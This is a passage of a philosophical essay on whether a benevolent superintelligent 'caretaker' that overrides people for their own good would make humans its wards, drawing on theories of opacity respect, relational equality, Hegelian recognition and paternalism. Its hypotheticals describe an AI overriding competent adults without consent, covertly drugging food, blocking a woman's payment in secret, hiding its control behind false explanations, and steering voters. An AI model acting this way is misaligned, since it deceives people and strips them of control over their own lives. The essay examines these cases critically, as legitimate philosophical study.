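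Galeotti herself doubts that distance is enough for respect. She describes doctors and nurses who walk into a patient's room, read the charts, take a temperature and discuss the case among themselves without speaking to the patient. They haven't intruded on who the patient is, but most people would find the treatment demeaning. A caretaker that closed the cliff path to everybody and never spoke to anyone would be just as insulting, even though it was just as discreet. The climber wants the caretaker to stay out of his head but also to talk to him.

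Galeotti's other objection is that oppressors have often kept people down by not seeing them, as when dinner guests treated the servants as statues. Respect that disregards someone's sex, religion or background may repeat that treatment. This objection counts mainly against Sangiovanni, who thinks where people come from should not affect how we treat them. Carter's rule covers only people's abilities as agents, so a caretaker that followed it could still notice that a man was deaf and sign to him. Galeotti's own solution is to regard people as entitled to choose what to show and what to hide. People whose caretaker could read their minds would keep that choice only if it behaved as though it couldn't.

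### State, doctor or friend

Carter accepts that opacity doesn't suit every relationship. It would be strange for a wife to ignore how bad her husband is with money, and a psychiatrist can't treat a patient without assessing his thinking. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (2022), Carter argues that this supports his account, because where opacity is out of place, we also tend to favour treating people unequally. For example, a good doctor spends longer with a patient who forgets his pills.

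A defender of the caretaker can say that it is more like a doctor or a friend than a state, and a private benefactor may have more freedom than a government. Christopher Nathan raised that possibility against Carter. If only the state owes people opacity, individuals may fit their help to other people's failings as they please, but if individuals are somehow acting for the state, their ordinary judgements of one another become wrongs. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) distinguishes two positions in reply. On the "state only" position, only the state owes people opacity. On the "twofold" position, individuals owe one another opacity about the basic abilities of an agent, and the state also owes it about some less basic abilities. A philanthropic caretaker would escape the duty of opacity on the first position but not on the second.

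The caretaker knows people as a doctor does and may be as fond of them as a friend, but it has the powers of a state, so it should be held to the standard for states when it overrides people. People tolerate a doctor's knowledge partly because they went to the doctor and can go to another. Owen can stop confiding in a friend who lectures him about betting, but he can't leave the caretaker, and it can block his account whether he likes it or not. When people ask for its advice, it can behave like a doctor, provided it doesn't later use what they said when asking as a reason to restrict them.

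However, Sangiovanni makes an exception to opacity where people have authorised others to look more closely, and any plausible version of the opacity requirement needs one. Voting for a caretaker wouldn't count as authorisation, just as voting for a government doesn't give it access to your medical records. But if Owen had specifically agreed to have his weaknesses studied and managed, Carter's argument would give him little to complain about. Anyone who thinks wardship degrades even people who have agreed to every part of it needs a different argument.

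The rule, as Carter presents it, also concerns comparisons between citizens. A caretaker that closed the cliff path to everybody would seem to comply, because it would treat prudent and reckless climbers alike. Yet it may close the path because it thinks it can judge the drop better than they can. If the caretaker falls within the same range as the climbers, as another being that can give and answer reasons, then this difference in ability should not count either. Some philosophers think that every paternalistic act involves a negative judgement of someone's competence, and on their view no caretaker that overrides competent adults for their own good could comply with this extended rule. The extension would cover much of what people dislike about wardship, but it would also condemn laws that make adults wear seat belts, unless lawmakers had a reason other than knowing better.

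## Whether a nonhuman mind can be a social superior

Two people can have the same moral status and still be master and servant. If wardship degrades humans, it must do so by putting them in a low social position like the servant's. Defenders of relational equality, the ideal of people living together with no one socially superior or inferior, have tried to explain what makes a position low and why being in one is bad even for someone who lives well. But they had human superiors in mind, and their explanation may not apply to a machine.

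### The complaint about standing below someone

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that egalitarians should try to abolish relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, and to build a democratic community, rather than focus on goals such as dividing resources so that nobody envies anybody else. Samuel Scheffler also treats equality as an ideal for relationships. On his account, a couple have an egalitarian relationship when each partner lets the other's important interests limit their joint decisions as much as their own do. The caretaker could easily give people's interests as much weight as its own, but it doesn't make decisions jointly with them, as Scheffler's couple do with each other.

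Niko Kolodny argues most directly that standing below someone is objectionable in itself. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short account of his book of the same name, he writes that fair distribution and natural rights cannot explain many familiar political ideas, and that people also value "noninferiority". *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) gives the example of a country that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Black people there are as safe as white people and have as much power, but they still have a complaint about their status. The wardship objector needs this kind of complaint because it doesn't depend on anyone being less well protected.

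James Wilson (2024), in a review of *The Pecking Order*, lists unequal power, authority and regard as components of inferiority. Someone has authority in this sense if people habitually obey them, whether or not they should. The caretaker has power over the climber whenever it closes the path. It would also have authority if people habitually turned back at its signs, and it would receive greater regard if they treated its wishes as more important than one another's.

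Kolodny thinks some "tempering factors" make an inequality of this kind less objectionable or remove the objection entirely. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) gives the examples of a flight attendant, who can give passengers orders only during the flight, and a teacher, who can tell students to do only certain things. An inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship, such as fellow citizens. If the caretaker can be a social superior at all, its superiority is untempered, because its power lasts for life, extends to any choice that might harm someone and can't be escaped.

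Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, points out that Kolodny never says what interest a claim against inferiority protects. A claim to be helped, by contrast, can rest on an interest in living a flourishing life. Kolodny argues indirectly that without a claim against inferiority, we could not fully explain why discrimination and corruption are wrong. This approach is reasonable, but our convictions about discrimination and corruption concern how humans treat one another, so we can't infer from them whether people have the same claim against a machine.

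### A force of nature or a ruler

Humans have a superior if the caretaker is the kind of agent that can rank above people. If it isn't, they depend on it the way a farmer depends on rain, which can determine whether he has a good year but doesn't rank above him.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend comparing systems such as red-light cameras to impersonal forces. They argue that automating official decisions would make people freer and more equal. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has discretion over the people he meets, whereas a machine that applies a rule has no moods and nobody needs to flatter it. In discussing inherited laws, Kolodny argues that the dead cannot be our social superiors because we have no ongoing social relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram apply the same argument to automated systems.

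This is plausible for cameras. But Sparks and Jayaram also say it makes no sense to blame or resent an automated process, and they admit in a footnote that this would not be true of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. The caretaker fits that description, since it wants people to do well and acts on its own judgement.

Pettit's test for agency doesn't require consciousness. On this test, an agent reliably achieves its goals across a range of circumstances, guided by how it represents them. Some agents only choose among ready-made plans, like lifeguards with a drill for each emergency. Others make new plans, like a local council that works out how to deal with an unfamiliar danger. Rain has no goals and would not follow the climber if he took another path, but the caretaker would close that path too. The caretaker is therefore a plan-making agent, even if it has no feelings.

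Agency isn't enough for Kolodny, though. He accepts that states are agents, but he doesn't think that a state can be anyone's superior.

### The restriction to natural persons

Kolodny thinks only natural persons can stand in relations of inferiority. According to Pettit, Kolodny considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. Pettit agrees, although he thinks collectives can dominate people. If the caretaker could likewise dominate people but not outrank them, the wardship objection would lose its separate complaint about rank and have to rely on domination.

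In his 2025 replies, Kolodny says only that the restriction "seems plausible in itself". It is plausible for collectives, and his own theory suggests why. In a passage that Sharp quotes, he says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". A taxpayer who resents his rank can complain about the officials and ministers behind the tax office, so he can still make his complaint if we leave the office itself out of the ranking. But if no human directs the caretaker, there is nobody else to complain about, and leaving the caretaker out of the ranking would rule out the complaint without answering it.

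The word "natural" doesn't settle whether a nonhuman mind can be a social superior. Lawyers use it to distinguish human beings from artificial persons such as companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI, between people, who belong to the human species, and persons, which the law creates as holders of rights. In those terms, the caretaker could become a legal person but could never be one of the people.

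But a social superior doesn't have to be human. If benevolent visitors from another planet took over our hospitals and cliff paths and expected us to comply, most of us would think we had acquired superiors. Being manufactured shouldn't rule someone out either. A queen whom scientists had grown from a synthetic embryo would still rank above her subjects.

Kolodny also suggests that our dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. That might explain why people would resent a human ruler more than a mechanical one. But we can't judge from a feeling's origin when it is appropriate, and people might well come to resent a machine that talked to them every day and sometimes forbade them things.

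A better restriction would require an individual mind that deals with people, understands its position in relation to them, and can endorse or refuse that position. The visitors and the queen would meet this condition, but a tax office would not. The caretaker would probably meet it too, though this is less certain if it runs as thousands of copies with different jobs, because it might then resemble a civil service more than a monarch. Even then, each copy could outrank the people it dealt with, much as a colonial officer did.

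The condition that a superior must deal with people also excludes some superintelligences. Icardi discusses a gentle giant who could rule a village but goes to live on a hill and leaves everyone alone. Republicans generally say that he still dominates the villagers, whereas Kolodny denies that they are his inferiors. Similarly, a superintelligence that spent its time proving theorems and never interfered with anyone might be dangerous, but it wouldn't be our social superior just because it was cleverer.

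A caretaker might try to avoid the charge by hiding, blaming a rockfall for the closed path and letting people think they ran their own affairs. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, people are subordinate only if they are aware of the other's greater power, so a secret caretaker would subordinate nobody. But Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, reports Kolodny's argument that people who discovered a hidden hierarchy might still complain about their position before they knew. This seems right, because otherwise a caretaker could end people's wardship by concealing it from them.

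### Everyone in the same position

Even if the caretaker is a superior, its defender can reply that all humans would be equally subordinate to it, so no human would rank below another. This would be a considerable achievement. A housemaid who now answers to an employer, a landlord and an immigration officer would have only one superior, which would treat her employer the same way. Sparks and Jayaram explain that Kolodny counts a lottery as an equal procedure because everyone equally lacks influence over it. A caretaker that took instructions from nobody would be equal in that sense.

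However, this reply addresses a complaint about other humans, not one about the caretaker. Nobody minds having no influence over a lottery because no one else decides the result, but the caretaker does decide. Sharp remarks that choosing one's next master together with a million fellow bondsmen would do little to temper one's servitude, and being the equal of those bondsmen would do even less. The reply answers the whole complaint about rank only if the caretaker cannot be a superior, which is the question at issue.

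The wardship objection carries different weight for people of different rank. A housemaid might reasonably exchange many human superiors for one machine, especially if she feels her rank mainly in comparison with her neighbours. Her employer would gain less from the exchange and might object more. People who now have few superiors may therefore raise the objection more readily.

The reply also assumes that the caretaker treats everyone alike. If it blocked Owen's betting sites but let Nadia manage her own money, their neighbours would learn that the best judge in the world trusted Nadia more than Owen. They might start to treat Owen with less respect, even though the caretaker didn't intend this.

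Some people might also be able to avoid the caretaker. *Analog Privilege* (Lévesque, 2024) describes elites who escape AI systems and receive personalised treatment instead. If ministers could see human doctors and appeal to human judges while everyone else dealt with the caretaker, having to deal with it would become a mark of low rank.

### People who direct the machine

Humans who owned or controlled the caretaker could rank above the rest. Sharp explains a principle that Kolodny calls supersession: if A controls how B uses its power over C, then C is subordinate to A. If three shareholders could tell the caretaker which treatments to impose, the woman who would refuse hers would rank below three human beings. The objector wouldn't have to settle anything about machine minds, and the restriction to natural persons wouldn't answer the objection.

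How closely the shareholders directed it would matter. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose lending algorithm just transmits the will of its officials, because customers had no say in the design and can't contest the results. They still think it better to live under general rules than under officials' case-by-case decisions. If the shareholders had to set a policy in advance, the woman would at least know what to expect and wouldn't need to court their favour.

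One remedy would be for the designers to fix the caretaker's values and then give up control. If Kolodny is right about the dead, the designers could no longer be anyone's superiors once they had died. But *Relational egalitarianism is not about egalitarian relationships* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that relational egalitarians who tie their view to actual relationships should give it up, because it could not deal with justice between generations that never meet. If their view extends beyond actual relationships, people born under the caretaker might have a complaint against the designers for settling their position before they were born. In any case, the caretaker would still be in charge.

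The alternative is to give everyone control over the caretaker. Kolodny thinks that equality at the top of a chain of command tempers inequality further down, which is how he reconciles equality with elected officials. According to Wilson, this requires citizens to be able to choose officials, overrule their decisions and give them directives that they follow. If people had all these powers over the caretaker, it would be their exceptionally able servant, and neither it nor its owners would rank above them.

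The caretaker case includes no such control, and adding it would be difficult. Kolodny requires citizens' influence to be informed and autonomous. A mind that understood voters better than they understood themselves might persuade them to demand whatever it had already decided to do. Even in existing representative democracies, Sharp thinks voters and politicians have power over each other, and he doubts that voters are clearly at the top. If the official were a superintelligence, it would be much harder to tell who was directing whom.

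### Equality between very unequal minds

If humans and a superintelligence could never relate as equals, there might be little point in complaining that they don't. Philosophers have begun to discuss a similar problem about animals. In *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)* (2022), Andreas Bengtson observes that relational egalitarians have considered only humans, and adults in particular. He argues that the implications for animals depend on the version of relational egalitarianism. *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals* (2023), which he wrote with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, discusses beings with different moral status.

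Magaña (2025) argues that relational egalitarians can overcome three apparent obstacles to including animals: animals can't take part in reciprocal relationships, they lack a sense of their own worth, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals. All three obstacles are less serious for humans under a superintelligence. The climber can argue with it and hold it to its promises. He cares about his position, and the superintelligence's greater intellect is not a good reason to think he has lower moral status. If social equality between humans and dogs is conceivable, a gap in intelligence can't by itself rule out equality between humans and a superintelligence.

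The caretaker might still have difficulty doing its part. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that people relate as equals only if they both treat and regard one another as equals. If regarding the climber as an equal meant thinking that he judged danger equally well, an honest caretaker couldn't do it. But it could believe that he mattered as much as anyone and had as much authority over his own life. The obstacle would then be its refusal to act on that belief when it closed the gate.

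Children show that incapacity doesn't by itself cancel the claim to equality. Kolodny thinks that individuals have claims against inferiority from birth. If so, something other than a baby's helplessness must make its parents' power over it acceptable. The reason may be that this power ends and the child becomes an equal citizen with its parents, a prospect the caretaker doesn't offer humans.

A defender could also say that equality isn't the only thing that matters. Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* suggest this response for people whose disabilities prevent them from living as social equals, since we still have humanitarian reasons to care for them. This would justify the caretaker's medicine, but the defender would also have to concede that the caretaker's patients lack something, when most of them can live as equals with one another.

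### Obeying without being inferior

Obeying someone doesn't always lower a person's standing. People who share a street or a country have to settle some matters together even though they disagree. Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that one form of equality requires authority. When people accept the result of a procedure that gave each of them an equal say, none of them has to submit to another's greater power. If the climber's town voted to close the path, he could obey without becoming his neighbours' inferior.

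This kind of authority comes from the equal procedure, not from the wisdom of the decision. The caretaker would not have this authority, however well it judged the danger of cliffs. A better judge might have some other claim to obedience, and Estlund warns democrats not to assume that they can easily answer the case for rule by the wise. But even if the wisest ought to rule, it wouldn't follow that they ruled as equals.

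*Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that unequal power and authority are at best contingently related to social inequality. Motorists stop when a school crossing attendant raises her sign, for instance, but nobody thinks she outranks them. Kolodny could answer that her power lasts half a minute and covers one stretch of road. On Kolodny's view, the caretaker's power has to be limited if people are to avoid inferiority, whereas the essay's argument implies that they could avoid it by changing how they and the caretaker regard one another, even if the caretaker kept all its power.

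Four devices might temper the caretaker's position.

| Device | What would change | Complaint it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited remit | The caretaker could stop deadly risks but not interfere in marriage, work or worship | Its authority extends to every part of life | People must still obey it about deadly risks |
| Right to refuse | The woman could decline treatment without losing anything else | It has power over her body | It might still give people unequal regard |
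| Equal forms of address | Nobody would bow to it or use a title, and it would be as courteous as it expected others to be | It receives more regard than people do | A courteous ruler is still a ruler |
| Duty to give reasons | It would explain each closure and reopen the path if it was wrong | Its word is beyond criticism | It would judge the reasons itself |

The duty to give reasons would do more for people's standing if they could also hold the caretaker to account. Sparks and Jayaram observe that in a caste system the upper castes may judge the lower ones, but the lower castes can't appropriately blame or resent them in return. Citizens, by contrast, can reproach an official who treats them badly, and the official will usually feel it. Sparks and Jayaram think this mutual vulnerability may be a necessary part of social equality. A caretaker with a will could be a proper target for blame.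 But if it listened to the climber's reproaches with perfect patience and never changed what it did because of them, he would still have little standing.

The right to refuse also depends on what a person would lose by refusing. If the woman could decline one treatment only by giving up all the caretaker's medicine, she would hardly be free to decline. Sharp points out that escape from a ruler depends partly on how institutions are designed, since easier migration makes any particular state easier to leave. Several independent caretakers, or a region without one, would also let people leave a particular caretaker, though someone who needed insulin could not move to a place that lacked it.

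A caretaker that let every competent adult refuse its decisions about their own lives would no longer override anyone for their own good, so it would not be the caretaker in the test case. The other three devices are compatible with overriding people. The caretaker could let the climber marry whom he liked, politely explain its decision and let him argue against it, and still keep the gate locked.

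## Whether a superior being's regard can confer standing

A defender of the caretaker can concede that the caretaker would have far more power than anyone else and still deny that people would be its pets, because it would sincerely regard them as persons. It would believe that the climber had a life of his own to lead and reasons worth hearing, which few people believe of their dogs, and it would talk to him on that basis.

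Philosophers call this kind of regard recognition. Iser (2026), in *Recognition*, explains that to recognise someone as an autonomous agent is to admit that she is one and to value her for it, and that this often obliges you to treat her accordingly. The 2013 version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a wide use of the word from a narrow one. In the wide use, anyone who gives due regard to something valuable recognises it, even if it cannot notice, as a forest cannot. In the narrow use, which most theorists prefer, recognition is mutual and takes place between persons. A good dog owner recognises her dog in the wide sense, so the defender needs the narrow one.

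### Hegel's master and bondsman

The demand for mutuality comes mainly from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, first published in 1807, he argues that a being is fully conscious of itself only when another self-conscious being acknowledges it. "Action from one side only would be useless", he writes, because each being has to do for the other what it asks of the other.

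Hegel then describes two selves who meet without any such understanding. Each is certain of itself but not of the other, and each tries to prove that it is more than a living body by showing that it doesn't cling to life. They fight to the death. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to acknowledge him, so the winner gains acknowledgment only if the other gives in out of fear. The one who gives in becomes the bondsman, and the winner becomes the master.

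Hegel thinks the master has failed, even though the bondsman works on things for him to consume and acknowledges him without being acknowledged in return. The master wanted an independent self to confirm his own independence, but he has made the only candidate dependent on him.

The bondsman gradually gains what the master has missed, discovering that he has a "mind of his own" through work that seemed to express only someone else's ideas. He has feared for his whole existence, and his service teaches him to restrain his desires. His work also leaves lasting things in which he can see himself, while the master's enjoyment disappears with each thing he consumes.

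In the caretaker case, the inferior seeks recognition from the superior, so the master's problem doesn't arise in the same form. The caretaker depends on nobody, has no reason to flatter people and is an excellent judge. If recognition is worth more when it comes from someone independent and competent, the caretaker's would be worth more than anyone else's.

Recognition must still be mutual. If the caretaker has no use for people's acknowledgement, the recognition is one-sided. If it does want their acknowledgement, it has the master's problem, because the people acknowledging it rely on it for food and medicine. A caretaker that wanted real recognition would therefore have a reason to make people less dependent on it.

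The caretaker case also reverses Hegel's division of labour. The superior does the work and the inferiors consume the results, so people might combine the bondsman's subordination with the master's fleeting enjoyment. The amateur boatbuilder would escape this, because he could still see himself in his boat. But Hegel adds that if someone has felt only slight anxiety, and never fear for his whole existence, his independence of mind is mere stubbornness. He also says that a person who has never staked his life may be recognised as a person without having "attained the truth of this recognition". If we took this literally, closing the cliff path would be a grave loss. That is hard to believe, because most of the people we respect have never risked their lives, and the climber would be risking his without an opponent who could recognise him.

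According to the Cambridge Blog, some recent interpreters deny that Hegel's chapter on the master and bondsman concerns social practices or history, and some read the two figures as reason and the "inferior" faculties within a single mind. The case for mutual recognition between humans and a superintelligence therefore can't rest on Hegel's authority.

### Kojève's version

Many readers know the story through Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel's book in Paris in the 1930s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)* calls his interpretation truly original because he read Hegel through Marx and Heidegger. Arthur (1983) notes that Kojève put the master and servant at the centre of the book, in a quasi-Marxist way. In Hegel's text, their relationship is one stage of a much longer argument.

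*Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* presents his view that mastery is "an existential impasse" because the master has risked his life for the recognition of someone he uses as a thing, which doesn't count as recognition by a man. *Masters and Slaves*, in First Things, quotes his claim that what makes someone human is the wish to "impose himself on another man" and win that man's recognition.

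Friends recognise each other without either having tried to subdue the other, which counts against Kojève's view that recognition must be won in a fight. If he were right, regard that the caretaker simply gave people would do little for them, because they wouldn't have won it and never could. Hegel begins with mutual recognition and treats the fight as a failed attempt to reach it. An objector who follows Hegel can say that the caretaker's regard is inadequate because it is one-sided, without claiming that people must win a fight for it.

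### Love, respect and esteem

The German philosopher Axel Honneth developed Hegel's idea into a theory of what people need from one another. In *Recognition* (1998), he argues that a threefold distinction like Hegel's can support a plausible modern ethics. He identifies three forms of recognition, linking love to self-confidence, respect to self-respect, and esteem to self-esteem.

The philosopher Charles Taylor calls recognition a "vital human need". On this view, people learn to value themselves and their projects partly from how others see them, so a society that presents a demeaning picture of some of its members injures them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frantz Fanon's account of how racism and colonialism severely harmed people psychologically by demeaning them as inferior humans. A welfarist can accept this, because such harm makes lives go worse. An unflattering picture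 is not always misrecognition. A mediocre painter may feel slighted when nobody calls him a genius, but he has no complaint, whereas competent adults would have a complaint if their caretaker saw them as children.

Love is the easiest of the three for a caretaker to offer. A parent's unconditional care gives a baby a trust in itself and the world that later helps it value its own projects, and a caretaker that never tired could provide such care very reliably. Most theorists of love think that feeling matters too, so a caretaker without feelings could provide only the caring behavior. Humans could love the caretaker back, as people have loved gods and kings far above them. But people also love their pets, and dogs seem to love them back, so mutual love wouldn't show that humans were more than pets.

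Respect, in Honneth's sense, is regard for someone as an autonomous agent with equal rights. For most of history, societies treated women and people of colour as if they were children, incapable of responsibly shaping their communities' norms. A caretaker that protected people's rights against one another but gave them no say in its own rules would put everyone in a similar position. It could respect people fully only by changing this arrangement. Humans could respect the caretaker by telling it the truth and keeping their promises to it. If it were a person, they would also owe it restraint about copying or deleting it, but this would require no sacrifice because they couldn't do either against its will.

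People are esteemed for particular qualities and achievements, and Honneth ties esteem to contributions to the common good. The caretaker could esteem the boatbuilder for his patience, just as a running coach can admire an athlete who is slower than a car. It would have more trouble esteeming him for contributing something it needed. Pretending to do so would make matters worse, because insincere praise isn't real esteem and is arguably insulting. Humans could admire the caretaker enormously, but often without understanding what it had done. If it cared about their esteem, it would again be in the master's position, admired by people who were not competent to judge it.

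### Making claims on a superintelligence

Darwall, who distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect, later proposed a way of recognising people that depends less on warmth or good opinion. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of getting someone to stop standing on your foot. You could make him see that you are in pain, which gives a reason to anyone who can relieve it. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts your demand, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that he must answer to you if he ignores it. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, because it exists only where people can make claims on one another.

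Darwall argues that making a demand of someone, even within a hierarchy, presupposes an authority that both people share as free and rational agents. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups has an authority over him that he doesn't have over her. But she expects him to accept the order as a reason, not merely as a threat, and she would blame him for refusing without an excuse. Blame makes sense only if he could see for himself that he was at fault, so she has to assume that he can hold himself responsible.

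Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, is tempted to extend this conclusion to all talk that we expect someone to understand, as opposed to the way we "chatter to a pet". So if the caretaker told the climber not to climb and blamed him for disobeying, it would be committed to treating him as someone who shared authority with it.

Darwall doesn't think advice carries this commitment. You can tell a patient that she ought to take her medicine, and ask her to trust you, without supposing that she could ever see the reason for herself. Locking a gate doesn't carry it either, because it demands nothing of anyone. A caretaker could therefore avoid the commitment by using only advice, locked gates and drugs slipped into soup. If Darwall is right, giving the climber an order would show more respect than locking the gate.

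A ruler can also make the commitment and betray it, as slave owners did for centuries. Korsgaard finds something "especially perverse" in giving commands to slaves, because the owner exploits the capacities that make a slave more than an object, but owners gave those commands without freeing the people they enslaved.

God is the nearest thing to a superintelligence in Darwall's writings. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, explains that Darwall agrees with divine command theorists that obligation involves somebody's authority to make demands, but thinks it incoherent to say that God alone has this authority. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf believed that God commands us to recognise one another's dignity and rights. Darwall replies that such a command undermines itself if only God has the standing it tells us to recognise.

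Even so, people might share authority with a superior without sharing it equally. In giving her order, the sergeant assumes that the private can answer for himself, but not that his demands on her count for as much as hers on him. A superintelligence could likewise grant the climber some authority and claim more for itself. Darwall can answer that superior knowledge doesn't create authority. In an example that Stern reports, an expert in Chinese cooking may know exactly how you should prepare your dinner but can't insist that you do it his way. This is right about knowledge, but a superintelligence might also be better at making and answering claims, the ability Darwall relies on. Darwall needs to explain why that difference shouldn't count, and Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect might provide an explanation.

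Humans couldn't force a superintelligence to answer to them, but much of what Darwall means by accountability doesn't require force. Only the person you have injured can demand compensation, release you from paying it, or forgive you. Suppose the caretaker closed the path for a whole summer because of a faulty sensor. If it regarded the climber as entitled to hold it to account, it would admit the fault, offer to make up for the lost summer, and consider itself in his debt until he released it. If it only repaired the sensor, it would be treating the closure as an error but not as a wrong to him. An owner who leaves her dog in a hot car may feel terrible, but she doesn't think she owes a debt that the dog could release her from.

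Stern doubts that obligations depend on demands. He thinks his dog's suffering may be enough to oblige him to take her to the vet, although she can't demand it. Darwall has to say that the moral community makes the demand on her behalf, which Stern finds unnecessary and implausible. If Stern is right, a superintelligence could owe humans a great deal without recognising any authority in them. But then it might owe them care only in the way Stern owes it to his dog. Anyone who argues that humans would not be pets therefore has to show that they could make claims on the superintelligence as well as receive its care.

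### Finding standing or granting it

On Darwall's view, the climber already has standing, whether or not the caretaker recognizes it, just as a debt exists whether or not the debtor admits it. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* notes that for Darwall some demands are "in force" even if nobody has made them.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue instead that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful. Maritime law, for example, lets a court arrest and sell a ship because its owners may be out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose similar bundles for some AI systems. They define dignity as an especially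 weighty form of recognition respect owed to an entity "by virtue of its collectively enacted status as a person". They cite Darwall for this definition, but he derives people's authority from a competence they have, not from a collective decision.

| Question | If recognition responds to standing | If recognition creates standing |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the climber a person? | His ability to make claims and answer them | A community's practice of treating him as one |
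| What does the caretaker do by recognising him? | It sees what he already is | It helps to make him a person |
| What happens if it stops? | It wrongs him, and he keeps his moral standing | He may lose his standing |
| How can he protest? | By saying that he is a person whatever it thinks | By saying that the old practice worked better |

A community that grants standing can also withdraw it. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can shift with the balance of power between groups, and that the human bundle is "not immutable". They consider this a danger, and warn that widespread acceptance of AI persons could devalue human beings. They also note that individuals can rarely change such norms alone. This protects people somewhat when power is spread among many, but not when one agent has most of it, as in the caretaker case. They add that guardianship gives a ward a limited personhood, as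 it does for children and the Whanganui River. If humans held limited personhood because a superintelligence was their guardian, the wardship objection would still apply in full.

The view that recognition creates standing also fits poorly with most people's belief that slavery wronged people who were already persons, however Roman society regarded them. Leibo and colleagues can reply that our practice of dignity grew out of painful experience of treating people as mere means, and that this is reason enough to keep it. That is a good reason for us, but a superintelligence would not have had that experience and might find another practice more useful.

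A follower of Hegel could hold that recognition creates standing only when it is mutual. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes recognising someone as taking her to be able to undertake responsibilities and exercise authority. On this view, the caretaker couldn't confer standing unilaterally, because its authority to confer it would depend on others recognising the caretaker. This would protect humans only if the caretaker needed their recognition, and it might not, since several superintelligences could recognise one another and leave humans out.

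The defender's best argument is that people's moral status doesn't depend on the caretaker, but their social status partly does, because social status is a matter of how others may treat them. Sincere recognition could then raise people's social status if the caretaker acted on it. But if the caretaker remained free to change how it acted, people would keep that higher status only as long as it chose.

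### Whether recognition among humans is enough

If people can get the recognition they need from one another, the caretaker's opinion of them may not matter much. The boatbuilder probably cares most about what other boatbuilders think of his boat, and his wife's love doesn't depend on a machine's approval. Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas think it is enough for people to have everyone's respect and the esteem of some family, friends or fellow group members. People under foreign rule have often kept their pride through their own churches, songs and schools.

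But even this proposal requires respect from everyone, including the caretaker, with whom everyone has to deal. Some theorists also think people need the esteem of society as a whole to appear in public without shame. The colonised people Fanon described had families and friends who valued them, but the colonisers' contempt still harmed them. The low opinion of a caretaker that was nearly always right would be even harder to dismiss.

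Humans also show respect for one another partly by letting each other make their own decisions. The climber's friends may think he is reckless and still say that it is his life, and normally they would show that they meant it by letting him go. Once the caretaker has locked the gate, the friends can still argue on the climber's behalf, but they can't leave the decision to him because the caretaker has already made it.

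## Whether superior care is an insult

The climber's friends leave the decision to him, which implies that he is fit to make it, but the caretaker locks the gate, which seems to imply that he isn't. Paternalism means interfering with someone, or acting for them, without their consent and for their own good. Several philosophers think it is wrong because it implies that the person is unfit to decide. If they are right, an interference can insult people even when it does them nothing but good, which gives the objector the kind of reason the welfarist demanded.

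The accounts differ most over interference that, unlike a locked gate, nobody notices. Suppose Ruth, a retired surveyor of sound mind, wants to invest her savings of 80,000 in her cousin's vineyard. She has read the business plan and knows that she may lose everything. The caretaker can tell that the vineyard would go bankrupt within three years. It doesn't argue with her or tell her anything false, but it blocks her payment, and by the time she tries again another buyer has the land. Ruth keeps her money, blames the bank and never learns what happened.

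### Four accounts of the wrong

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, writing about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, defined paternalism by what the paternalist takes over. According to Turner's *On the expressive theory of paternalism* (2023), she holds that it is wrong to try to assert one's will over a matter that is legitimately someone else's on the grounds that one's own judgement is better, because this fails to respect the other person as an equal. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), by the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell, quotes her remark that paternalism "delivers a special sort of insult to competent, autonomous agents". The savings were Ruth's to spend, and the caretaker took over the decision because its judgement was better. On Shiffrin's account, this wronged Ruth even though she did not know about it.

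Jonathan Quong focuses more on what the paternalist thinks of the other person. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2024) explains that he takes the core of paternalism to be a negative judgement about someone's capacity to advance her own interests, whether the supposed fault is in her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. His premise is that treating a sane adult as though she lacked this capacity, even temporarily, diminishes her moral status as a free and equal citizen. He sees a further wrong when the paternalist doesn't have the same low opinion of himself. The caretaker stopped the payment because it thought Ruth was about to mismanage her affairs, so Quong would also say that it wronged her.

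Cornell himself thinks the wrong depends on what an act expresses, whatever its motive. On his definition, an act is paternalistic if it appears to provide some benefit and implies that the agent knows better than the recipient what will benefit her. Such an act is "wrong in the same way that an insult is wrong", to the extent that its message is insulting in context. People can therefore be paternalistic by accident. Cornell imagines a park ranger who puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks, only to protect delicate lichens. There have been accidents on a nearby ledge, so Cornell thinks a climber could plausibly complain that the sign is paternalistic. Ruth's case is the reverse, because the caretaker acted for her good but she saw only a failed payment.

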